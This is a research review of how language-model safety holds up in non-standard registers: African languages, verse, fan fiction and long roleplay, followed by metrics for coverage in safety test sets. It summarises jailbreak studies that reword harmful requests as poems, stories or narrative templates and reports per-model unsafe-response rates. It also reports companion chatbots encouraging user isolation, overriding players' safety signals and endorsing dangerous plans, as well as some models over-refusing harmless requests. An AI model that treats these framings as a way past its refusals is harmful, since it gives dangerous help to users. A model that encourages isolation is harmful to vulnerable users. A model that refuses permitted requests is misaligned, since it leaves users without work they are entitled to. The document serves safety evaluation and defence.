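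The study tested guard models and chat models separately. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53.1% or less when classifying prompts in the African languages as harmful or harmless. Guessing would give about 50%, because half of the prompts are harmful. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guard models more often flagged harmless ones. General-purpose chat models were usually better at this task than the guard models.

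For the chat models' own answers, a judge model gave separate scores for how well each answer handled safety and for the quality of its language. These are the results for five of the ten models, out of 100:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
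| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B's language score fell from 74.1 in English to 8.4 in the African languages. Azime and colleagues found that many answers failed to help with harmful requests only because they were garbled, incomplete or off topic. They call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that a test that ignores language quality may overestimate safety. Confused answers can also lose points without giving any harmful help, so a low safety score here doesn't show how often the model gave unsafe responses.

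A garbled answer is useless to someone with a harmless question. The protection it gives against misuse may also disappear once a model learns the language better, as it did for encoded text between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

GPT-5.6 Luna is evidence that a model doesn't have to become less safe in a language as it learns to write it better. It wrote the African languages well, and its safety score in them was only 2.1 points lower than in English. However, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which may have favoured Luna's answers.

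## Verse and fan fiction

The main studies of verse and fan fiction both found high rates of unsafe answers, but only the verse study measured the gap between registers, because it compared poems with the same requests in plain prose. The fan fiction study compared stories with other prompts that researchers had already designed to get past refusals.

### Requests converted into verse

The verse study, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, appeared in November 2025. It used 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a test set from the industry consortium MLCommons, with 100 for each of 12 types of harm. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the requests as poems. The researchers sent both versions of each request once to each of 25 models from nine developers, and three judge models labelled the roughly 60,000 replies by majority vote.

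On average, the unsafe-response rate was 8.08% in plain prose and 43.07% in verse, a register gap of 35 percentage points. The gap varied enormously between developers:

| Developer | Plain requests | Verse | Register gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | +62 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | +57 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.3% | 62.2% | +56 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | +49 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | +46 |
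| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | +38 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | +23 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | +7 |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | +3 |

One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, became safer, with its rate of unsafe answers falling from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from about 27 to about 7. Even if no request drew an unsafe answer both times, chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 times. The word "universal" in the study's title is therefore too strong.

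The low rates for Anthropic and OpenAI may be partly due to filters, because the researchers used each developer's default safety settings. But filters probably don't explain everything, since anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and run it without the company's filters, and its rate rose only from 0.8% to 8.9%.

Its smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, reached 23.3% in verse, the reverse of the study's general finding that larger models do worse. Qwen3 Max also did better than the smaller Qwen3 32B, and the three Gemini 2.5 models were within two points of each other. GPT-5 did worse than its mini and nano versions, but across the 1,200 converted requests, size poorly predicts which models will fail.

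Rates were higher in verse for all 12 types of harm. The increase was largest for requests that would violate someone's privacy, from 8.1% to 52.8%, and smallest for sexual content, from 11.9% to 36.5%.

Verse alone may not explain these gaps. In the same laboratory's later test of Qwen3-14B, Sorokoletova and colleagues used a rewriting instruction that asked for more than verse. If the first study used the same instruction, poems that only restated the requests might have had less effect.

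The labels should also be treated with some caution. All three judge models were among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the poems. Five people labelled 600 replies as a check, and the researchers report strong agreement. Their criteria counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so a reply labelled unsafe doesn't always contain usable instructions.

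In *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, Queiroz (2025) criticises this use of models as both writers and judges. Queiroz also objects that the researchers kept the poems private, did not separate features such as metre and rhyme, and tested only English and Italian. The later experiments on Qwen3-14B did separate those features, but they came from the same laboratory, so Queiroz's call for independent replication still applies.

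### Twenty handwritten poems

The researchers also wrote 20 poems of their own, in English and Italian, about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. On average, the 25 models gave unsafe answers to 62% of them. The rates ranged from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study gives no rates for the same 20 requests in prose, so the 62% does not measure the difference between verse and prose. With only 20 poems, a single answer also changes a model's rate by 5 points.

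Some models that handled the converted requests well did much worse on the handwritten poems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 45% of them and to 9.7% of the converted requests. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 35% and 5.5%. This may be because people write more effective poems than DeepSeek-R1 does, but the two sets also cover different subjects.

In eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, the study's first author, Piercosma Bisconti, suggests that the results may be too low because the researchers are bad poets. That would be true only if the quality of the poetry affected refusals. The experiments on Qwen3-14B point more towards missing trigger words as the reason poems avoid refusals, and a bad poem can lack those words as easily as a good one.

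### Newer models and other literary styles

In January 2026, Bisconti and colleagues reported testing 40 handwritten stories on the same 25 models and Gemini 3 Pro. The average unsafe-response rate was 71.3%. They again tested no matching plain requests, and each story came with an additional task, so the result does not isolate the effect of fiction. It is also unclear how many stories the average covers, because a table restricted to the ten most effective stories gives the same overall rate.

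A larger test from the same laboratory, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), does include plain requests. It covers 31 mostly newer models and rewords AILuminate requests in five literary and scholarly styles. The average rate was 3.84% for the plain requests and 55.1% for the reworded ones. By style, it ranged from 36.8% for stream-of-consciousness memoir to 64.7% for an imitation of old theological debate.

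The developers with the best and worst results were similar to those in the verse study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate across the five styles, at 9.2%, compared with 15.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 30.2% for GPT-5.4, 73.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both Claude 4.6 models gave no unsafe answers to reworded requests about weapons of mass destruction.

Five models appear in both studies, and those that did best with verse lost much of their advantage in the other styles:

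| Model | Unsafe in verse | Unsafe in the five other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6% | 61.5% |

If a model refuses harmful requests in verse, that is weak evidence that it will refuse them in other genres. The increases in unsafe replies are harder to interpret, because each of the five styles came with an analytical task that the plain requests lacked. Galisai and colleagues also told their judges to label doubtful replies unsafe, which would raise the rates most where replies are hard to judge.

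### Fan fiction compared with earlier templates

Fan fiction made up about half of the fiction conversations in WildChat, so a failure to refuse in this genre could affect a common kind of request. *Voices Across Registers* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to rewrite each of 290 harmful requests from two public test sets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, in 12 subgenres found on Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction website. The subgenres include screenplays, stories told in letters, slow-burn romances, and stories that move existing characters into a coffee shop.

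For comparison, the researchers used six prompt templates that earlier studies had developed to get past refusals. Several of these also use fiction, and one is in verse. The researchers did not include the requests in plain prose, so the study cannot show how much fan fiction raises the rate above its ordinary level.

Across eight models, the average unsafe-response rate was 73.1% for fan fiction and 27.8% for the templates:

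| Model | Fan fiction | Templates | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.7% | 15.3% | 75.4 | 5.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.2% | 19.8% | 70.4 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 34.2% | 48.8 | 2.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.4% | 18.3% | 48.1 | 3.63 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 72.8% | 29.4% | 43.4 | 2.48 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 68.6% | 26.0% | 42.6 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1% | 26.1% | 30.0 | 2.15 |
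| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.7% | 53.3% | 3.4 | 1.06 |

The evidence is strongest for the six small open models. Judging by the published fractions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro received only about 30 of the 290 requests. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.89 to 1.29, so fan fiction may have made no difference. This model also returned many empty replies to fan fiction, and the researchers counted these replies as safe.

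The verse template offers a partial outside check on the verse study. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 66.7% of the converted poems in the verse study, but to only about 17% of the requests made with the verse template. Among models released in 2026, the rate was about two-thirds for the two Gemma 4 models, 20% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 16% or less for the two Qwen3.5 models. The requests, judges and kind of verse differed between the studies, but 43.07% is still not a fixed rate for verse in general.

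Luo and colleagues used four judge models, including GPT-5.4 mini, which had also rewritten the requests. They counted a reply as unsafe if at least two judges did, so a tie counted as unsafe. This rule gave a higher unsafe rate for fan fiction than any single judge did, with individual judges' rates ranging from about 53% to 69%.

But the rule doesn't seem to have exaggerated the harm. One of the researchers read 200 replies without seeing the judges' labels, and counted a reply as harmful only if it contained usable detail, not just a vague scene. The researcher agreed with 99 of the 100 unsafe labels but also considered 48 of the 100 replies labeled safe to be harmful. If this sample is typical, the true rate for fan fiction is closer to 85%. The sample covered only the 12 subgenres, so it is unclear whether the judges missed as many harmful replies to the templates.

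### Length, structure and fictional framing

A control for prompt length used GPT-5.4 mini to rewrite the templates to the length of the fan fiction prompts, which also made the templates' prose more polished. This raised their average rate to about 35%, still about 38 points below fan fiction.

One of the rewritten templates worked almost as well as fan fiction on average. It sets the request in a vivid, detailed narrative scene of the same length, without imitating a fan fiction subgenre. Rewriting raised its success rate from 36% to 66% on HarmBench and from 42% to 72% on JailbreakBench, compared with 74% and 72% for fan fiction. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, its rate was well above fan fiction's. These results suggest that the conventions of fan fiction may matter less than the narrative.

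Luo and colleagues also used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. For all eight models together, their estimate was

log odds of an unsafe answer = constant + 1.80 × F + 1.06 × log(length)

where F is 1 for fan fiction and 0 otherwise. The odds are the probability of an unsafe answer divided by the probability of a safe one. At a given length, fan fiction multiplies these odds by e^1.80, or about 6.

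Switching to fan fiction has an estimated effect of 1.80, and making a prompt about 2.7 times as long has an estimated effect of 1.06, assuming natural logarithms. By the same estimate, making a prompt 5.5 times as long would have as much effect as switching to fan fiction. The researchers conclude that register matters more than length partly because the first number is 1.7 times as large as the second, but the two have different units. The fan fiction prompts alone provide better evidence against length, since their unsafe-response rate stayed flat between 650 and 1,000 characters.

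To test the effect of structure, the researchers tried 84 combinations, pairing each subgenre with each of the six templates and with no template. Fan fiction had an average rate of 76.9% without a template and between 57.2% and 83.4% with one. Only the vivid narrative template raised the rate, and adding verse lowered it to 60.1%.

Fan fiction can therefore produce unsafe answers without one of the earlier templates. Structure still mattered, since the best and worst templates were 26 points apart. All 84 combinations were fan fiction. The experiment had no ordinary short stories, and no non-fiction requests in the language of fan communities, so it cannot separate the effect of the genre from the effect of asking for a story.

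The results are limited as evidence about training data, because any fictional setting, not just these genres, may have led the models to comply. Luo and colleagues, who could not inspect the safety data, say that their results are consistent with poor coverage of these genres but do not demonstrate that the genres were missing. A direct test would add refusals in some subgenres to a model's training and check whether the unsafe-response rate fell more in those subgenres than in ordinary fiction.

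### Ratio and difference

Luo and colleagues tested two defences. One adds a short safety reminder to the instructions the model receives before the conversation. The other, SmoothLLM, makes ten copies of each request, randomly changes some of the text characters in each copy, and takes a majority vote over the results.

| Defence | Fan fiction | Templates | Difference (points) | Ratio of average rates | Mean of the models' ratios |
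|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 27.8% | 45.3 | 2.63 | 3.11 |
| Safety reminder | 33.7% | 8.0% | 25.7 | 4.21 | 6.31 |
| SmoothLLM | 47.9% | 13.2% | 34.7 | 3.63 | 6.75 |

Both defences made the models safer in both forms and reduced the difference between the forms, but the ratio rose. The researchers emphasise the ratio and recommend using it to score defences. A developer needs both figures, because the difference measures the absolute gap and the ratio measures the relative one.

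The safety reminder prevented 394 unsafe answers per 1,000 fan fiction requests and 198 per 1,000 template requests. Fan fiction had drawn 453 more unsafe answers per 1,000 requests than the templates, and the reminder reduced that gap to 257. A developer deciding whether to use the reminder should start with these numbers and the remaining rate of unsafe answers, which is still about one in three for fan fiction.

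The ratio stays the same when a defence removes the same proportion of unsafe answers for both forms. It rose because the reminder removed 71% of the unsafe answers to the templates but only 54% of those to fan fiction. A developer who tested the reminder only on the templates would therefore overestimate how well it works on fan fiction.

However, the ratio can be badly misleading as a score for a defence, because it has no upper limit as the lower rate approaches zero. SmoothLLM reduced Llama 3.2 3B's rate of unsafe answers from 66.4% to 3.3% for fan fiction and from 18.3% to 0.6% for the templates, but the ratio between the two rates rose from 3.63 to 5.50.

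Averaging the models' ratios makes this problem worse. With SmoothLLM, Qwen3.5-9B had a ratio of 22.55, mainly because it gave unsafe answers to only 3.3% of the template requests. The two Qwen models account for most of the rise in the mean ratio from 3.11 to 6.75. The mean for the other six models rose from 2.4 to 3.3.

Types of harm also rank differently by ratio than by unsafe-response rate. In the fan fiction study, physical harm had the highest mean ratio of the 16 categories, about 10, because the templates rarely worked for those requests. It also had the lowest unsafe-response rate in fan fiction, at 59.6%.

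The verse study's headline claim of increases of up to 18 times has the same weakness. It matches Qwen3 Max, whose rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.9% to 55.4%. In verse, gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe answers to 8.9% of requests, compared with 77.2% for Mistral's Magistral Medium. But the rate rose about elevenfold for gpt-oss-120b and only about threefold for Magistral Medium, so gpt-oss-120b looks far more vulnerable when the models are compared by relative increase.

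Neither the ratio nor the difference measures how much a defence hinders ordinary users, and Luo and colleagues did not test the defences on harmless fan fiction.

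## Roleplay conversations

The tests of verse and fan fiction sent a model one complete request and judged one reply, and SORRY-Bench does the same when it rewords requests as role-play. Roleplay on forums and chatbot sites is a long exchange in which each participant writes as a character, often without knowing where the story will go, so a harmful request may not appear in any single message.

### In character and out of character

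In play-by-post games, players take turns posting what their characters say and do, but they also need to talk as themselves. *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a forum with separate boards for the two. A player writes on one board that an archer draws a bow and aims at a bandit, and uses the other to work out the dice roll for the shot. Some groups mix both kinds of message, and *FIREBALL* (2023) gives "BRB, going to the bathroom" as an example of a line that doesn't belong to any character.

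Players mark lines they write as themselves "OOC", for "out of character", and some chatbot users do this too. In *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024), users of AI companions describe adding OOC notes to steer the AI away from discriminatory remarks. Formatting can also separate narration from speech. The instructions for role-playing models in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) require narration between asterisks and dialogue in quotation marks, and forbid the model from breaking character.

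The character also persists from one message to the next. Users write the characters themselves on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personalities. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) covers 2.1 million of these characters and finds that fan universes are central to the site. Teenagers studied in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) played out scenes with several characters, such as a troupe of travelling actors, in a single chat.

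Suppose a user and a model play rival bakers in a village contest. Early on, the user's baker swears to destroy the competition. Twenty messages later the user writes "Show me how you did it", and then "OOC: can we skip the judging? It makes me nervous."

A refusal rule learned from single requests fits this conversation poorly. The baker's oath contains a violent word but isn't a threat. The model needs the earlier turns to tell that "it" in "Show me how you did it" is a plaited loaf. In a story about a burglary, the same sentence could be a request for something harmful. The OOC note calls for a change to the story, which neither a refusal nor a reply in character would provide. Refusals are also ambiguous, because when the baker won't reveal a recipe, the model may just be playing the part.

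### Prompts that communities shared in 2023

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. Two of the websites, FlowGPT and AIPRM, supplied 84% of them.

The researchers classed 1,405 prompts (9.3%) as jailbreak prompts, meaning prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. They relied mainly on users' tags and on where a prompt appeared. The 9.3% does not measure how often people attempt jailbreaks, because five sources contributed only jailbreak prompts, 573 in all.

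Shen and colleagues do not report a total for roleplay or narrative prompts. They sorted the jailbreak prompts by similar wording into 131 groups, 11 of which had at least nine prompts. Prompts in one of those 11 groups requested answers in a narrative style, and prompts in the most widespread group gave the model a persona. Adding up group sizes would not produce a reliable count, because personas also appear in other groups.

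The researchers found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. Many of these ordinary prompts asked ChatGPT to play a virtual character. A filter that learned to block prompts resembling known jailbreaks could therefore block a lot of harmless roleplay.

A jailbreak prompt is a fixed text that people copy and reuse, so developers can collect it and train against it. By November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked on ChatGPT less than 10% of the time, although changing a few words restored some of their effect. Ordinary roleplay that drifts into harmful content leaves no fixed text to collect. It starts harmlessly, and the user may not have planned or wanted the change. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studied texts written by Character.AI users. Some users found that chatbots made a story too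 sexual or violent, while many found that the chatbots didn't go far enough.

### Training a model to play a role

Developers can give a model a character by writing instructions or by fine-tuning it on examples of the character's speech. Fine-tuning produces a more convincing character but can weaken refusals. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on each of 95 roles. The original model refused 98.5% of AdvBench's harmful requests, while the 95 fine-tuned versions refused 74.8% on average.

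Refusal rates depended heavily on the character. The version trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer from a series of horror films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The version trained as the physicist Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%, and the one trained as Queen Catherine refused 94.0%.

Zhao and colleagues also trained three models on ten of the roles and measured refusals on AdvBench and two other sets of harmful requests. These are the averages:

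| Model | Refusals before training | After ordinary role-play training | After modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The modified training first looks for examples likely to weaken refusals. For each example, the researchers measured how much more probable its reply became when they gave the original model a description of the character, and again when they added instructions to behave unsafely. If the unsafe instructions raised the probability more, they marked the example as risky. They then trained the model to minimize

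role-play loss + λ × (change from the original model on risky examples)

where a larger λ holds the model closer to its original behaviour. This recovered between 55% and 82% of the lost refusals, depending on the model, with almost no change in role-playing scores.

Some of the original loss of refusals may have nothing to do with characters, because further training on harmless instructions can also reduce refusals, as it did for Llama 3 in the experiments on fixed refusals by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues. Training another copy on the same amount of ordinary text would show how much the roles add. Results varied widely between characters, which suggests that the characters matter, although the training examples also differed in other ways. All three models are small and date from 2024, and many companion services create characters with instructions instead of fine-tuning.

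### Long conversations in character

Models tend to gradually drop a character set up by instructions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment in which models began to depart from their instructions within eight rounds (one user message and one reply each). One proposed explanation is that the model gives the instructions less attention as the conversation gets longer.

Refusals can improve as a persona fades. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 families play eight fictional characters. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds and consisted of either interview questions for the character or everyday requests, such as asking for a recipe. The researchers cut the conversations off at ten points, from beginning to end, and added a question from XSTest, a set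 of 450 safe and unsafe questions.

At the start of a conversation, models playing a character refused fewer unsafe questions than the same models without one. As the conversations grew longer, their refusal rates rose towards those of the models without a character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues show the rates only in charts, but the increase was statistically significant at every later point.

Wrongful refusals also rose in the interviews. After 102 rounds as Juno MacGuff, the teenager from the film *Juno*, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address. When it was not playing a character, it explained that she lives in a fictional world.

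The low refusal rate at the beginning probably overstates the danger. The judge model counted any reply without an explicit refusal as following the request, even if the reply was a joke or a digression in character. For example, a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott, the bumbling manager from *The Office*, responded to a question about shooting a politician by rambling about exposing how out of touch politicians are with the public.

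The experiment also followed a harmless conversation with a sudden, unrelated unsafe question, so it did not test a story that drifts towards harm. The trend can reverse when the conversation itself moves in that direction. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), which did not involve roleplay, models' replies remained less safe even after the simulated user's messages had become milder. This is probably because the models' earlier concessions were still part of the text they were continuing.

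A model can also drift into a character that nobody assigned. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a user confiding in Qwen 3 32B about a traumatic experience. The model gradually began acting as a devoted companion, encouraged the user's isolation and missed a possible allusion to suicide. When the researchers limited how far its internal activity could move from its usual assistant pattern, the model stayed supportive but pointed the user towards other people.

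*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond properly when a player steps out of the story. Three models each played a menacing game character in 240 eight-turn conversations, with instructions to stay in character but also to respect the player's safety signals. Qwen3-32B overrode these signals in 58% of conversations and Gemma 4 31B in 62%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite problem and broke character in 73%.

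Because another language model played the users and the method deliberately reused situations that had already caused failures, these percentages don't estimate what ordinary players would experience. They still show why a single refusal rate is a poor measure for roleplay. A model that leaves the story too readily would look safe on that measure while spoiling harmless games. The measure could also miss a model that ignores a player's request to stop, because the player may never have made a harmful request for it to refuse.

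### Outside tests of companion services

Companion services add their own character instructions, memory and filters to a language model, so outside audits test the whole product. In the audit covering the most services, *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) put 5,000 questions to 16 services and found an average unsafe-response rate of 65.1%. The conference version gives 17.7% for the baselines. The difference of about 47 percentage points does not measure a register gap, because the services may use weaker models or filters as well as characters.

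Results from longer conversations are more mixed. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used a language model to play nine vulnerable users of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. After 40 introductory exchanges, each simulated user went through risky scenarios lasting up to 15 turns each. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, and only 1.4% rejected what the user said or set a boundary. On Character.AI, 35.7% of replies were harmful.

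Replika's results depended heavily on the scenario. In risky sexual roleplay, 48.6% of its replies were harmful, compared with 2.1% in a roleplay about sexual consent. Most of its replies supported the user or repeated the user's own views. When a simulated user stated an intention to do something dangerous, 71.8% of these supportive or repeating replies were harmful, because agreeing encouraged the dangerous behavior.

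*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps with general chatbots in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played people who were thinking about or planning suicide. A judge model counted harmful behaviours, including giving dangerous instructions, minimising distress and discouraging human contact.

Replika and three Character.AI characters averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, against 5.0 for the four general chatbots. The general chatbots ranged from 12.0 for Grok 4.3 down to 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5, so a general chatbot is not automatically safer than a companion. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but their review did not check whether the judge model applied them correctly.

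The three audits can't be combined into one rate because one counts unsafe answers to questions, another counts harmful replies, and the third counts harmful behaviours per conversation. Refusal would be the wrong response to many of the messages, as it would be to children's disclosures of abuse, because it could leave someone in a crisis more isolated. These outside audits also don't cover how the companies test their own products.

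### Evidence from real users

Most of these results come from simulated users, who follow a script and rarely get bored, change their minds or make private jokes. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a campaign group, had adult researchers talk to Character.AI chatbots for 50 hours, but the researchers were testing the service rather than using it for enjoyment.

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They interviewed 16 people who used role-playing companions, then recruited 102 experienced users to chat for a week on a site modelled on Character.AI. The site ran GPT-4.1 with characters based on 500 popular ones, and the participants produced 17,305 exchanges. When flagged content appeared and how long it lasted varied more among people with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety. A filter with one fixed threshold may therefore suit some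 users badly.

The participants chose their own characters, but they knew that researchers were recording them. All were adults living in Australia, and the study excluded people with serious current mental-health conditions. Its main measures were mood, depression and flagged content, not refusals.

There is even less evidence on forum players. The large Character.AI studies analyse the texts that introduce characters, and Shen and colleagues collected prompts without the conversations that followed. None of the studies here continues real forum members' roleplay threads with a model and compares its refusals with those for the same requests in plain prose. Writing the plain versions would be difficult because, when a request emerges across 30 messages, a researcher has to decide what the player was asking for, and the player might disagree.

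## How coverage is measured

Researchers must measure what safety tests contain to show that the tests lack a register such as forum roleplay. The usual measures track topics and repeated phrases fairly well, but they reveal little about registers unless someone has labelled the registers first. Even when a register is well covered, researchers need enough test requests to rule out rare failures and a judge that can understand the answers.

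### Counting categories

The simplest measure takes a list of harms and asks how many of them appear in the dataset:

category coverage = categories with at least one request ÷ categories on the list

*Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage against the individual rules in safety policies from nine AI companies and four Chinese regulatory documents. Its program, POLARIS, turns such rules into test requests, and it produced at least one request for every rule. The test sets AdvBench and SORRY-Bench each covered 95.12% of the rules in Anthropic's policy, and they averaged about 95% and 96% respectively across the 13 sources. Yet merging near-duplicates shrinks AdvBench from 520 requests to 207. Because one request is enough to cover a rule, this measure can't detect repetition or a missing register.

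A stricter measure also considers how evenly the requests are spread. For *TRIDENT*, GPT-4o mini sorted the requests in seven datasets into 100 categories of harmful intent. The researchers then calculated the entropy of each dataset:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of requests in category i. H is 0 if all requests fall in the same category, and log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 if all 100 categories are equally common. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common categories that would produce the same score. The researchers' own dataset scored 6.21, equivalent to about 74 equally common categories. The other six datasets scored between 5.08 and 5.56, equivalent to about 34 to 47.

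That is a clear improvement in topic coverage, but H would be the same if every request were in plain prose. Researchers could apply the formula to registers instead if someone first labelled each request by register.

Category counts also depend on how the categories are defined. Lu and colleagues used a statistical topic model to count the themes in up to 100 requests from each dataset. They found 37 themes in SORRY-Bench, 11 in AdvBench and only one in AIR-Bench, a test set based on regulations and company policies. But AIR-Bench covered at least 87.5% of the rules from every source, so its single theme probably reflects the topic model more than the dataset.

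### Repeated wording

Self-BLEU measures how much the requests in a set repeat each other's wording. It adapts BLEU, a score that researchers designed for comparing machine translations with human ones. BLEU takes the shares of single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences in one text that also occur in the reference texts, and combines them by a geometric mean, with a penalty for very short texts. Self-BLEU compares each request with all the others:

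Self-BLEU = average over requests of BLEU(request, all other requests)

A high Self-BLEU score means a lot of repetition. The question "How long should I boil an egg?" and its Scots version, "How lang should I bile an egg?", share five of seven words and two of six word pairs, but no three-word sequence, so their BLEU score is zero or close to it. Self-BLEU therefore responds to dialect, but it can't distinguish a new dialect from a new subject, because a standard English question about a bicycle would score just as low against the first question.

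In *TRIDENT*, the seven datasets scored between 0.04 and 0.13. The paper's own dataset scored 0.04, although a language model had written it in the voices of many characters, from politicians to criminals. Two older datasets without this design also scored 0.04.

Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, report a Self-BLEU of 1.8 for requests written by people and about 3.4 for two sets written by language models. These numbers are not comparable with those in *TRIDENT*, because the scales seem to differ and Singhania and colleagues compared only ten requests at a time. Self-BLEU tends to rise with the number of requests, since each one has more texts to match.

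### Average distance between requests

To compare meanings rather than words, researchers use an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers, or vector. The usual measure of how far apart two vectors are is the cosine distance:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The distance between two requests' embedding vectors is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 1 when the embedding model represents the texts as unrelated. Averaging this distance over all pairs of requests gives a single diversity score.

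Singhania and colleagues calculated this score for four sets of requests that start a conversation. For each of seven types of harm, they drew ten requests at random, averaged the distances between them and repeated this 100 times.

| Source of the requests | Number of requests | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| People hired for the study | 117 | 0.84 |
| Multi-Jail, a public test set | 178 | 0.79 |
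| Mixtral 8x7B | 490 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 700 | 0.74 |

People wrote the most varied requests, which is plausible because each model worked from five human examples at a time. But the study gives no margin of error. The human set had only six requests about privacy, seven about dangerous devices and eight with sexual content, too few to draw ten different ones for any of those types.

An average distance can also hide a lot of repetition. For example, a set of 100 requests might contain only four different ones, each repeated 25 times. If the four are unrelated, each pair of different requests has a distance of 1 and each pair of copies has a distance of 0. About 76% of all pairs are different, so the average is about 0.76, almost the same as the score for Mixtral's 490 requests.

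A more diverse set of requests does not necessarily elicit more unsafe answers. In five-turn English conversations, the requests from Mixtral led to at least one unsafe answer 49.6% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the more varied human set.

### Coverage of a reference set

Another approach compares a test set with a reference set, such as an older benchmark. A reference request counts as covered if at least one test request lies within a chosen distance of it. Lu and colleagues define the score as

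coverage = Σ wᵢ × [1 if the nearest test request is within distance τ of reference request i, otherwise 0]

where τ is the threshold and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, a dozen versions of one question would count twelve times. Lu and colleagues therefore make each weight proportional to the distance between a request and its 15th nearest neighbour in its own set, so requests in crowded areas count for less. This reduces the weight of AdvBench's 24 questions about bombs. It does little about a request that appears only five times, because the 15th neighbour is then a different request. Using neighbours from the 1st to the 30th barely changed the results for most benchmarks.

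The threshold matters far more. These are the shares of four benchmarks that the POLARIS requests covered:

| Reference set | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 96.12% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| HarmBench | 45.15% | 73.91% | 93.21% |
| SORRY-Bench | 39.57% | 73.17% | 93.13% |
| SOSBench | 8.90% | 54.20% | 94.87% |

POLARIS covers about two-fifths of SORRY-Bench or nearly all of it, depending on the threshold. The threshold also changes how the benchmarks rank by coverage. SOSBench, which tests hazardous scientific knowledge, has by far the lowest coverage at a threshold of 0.4, but at 0.6 it has higher coverage than HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

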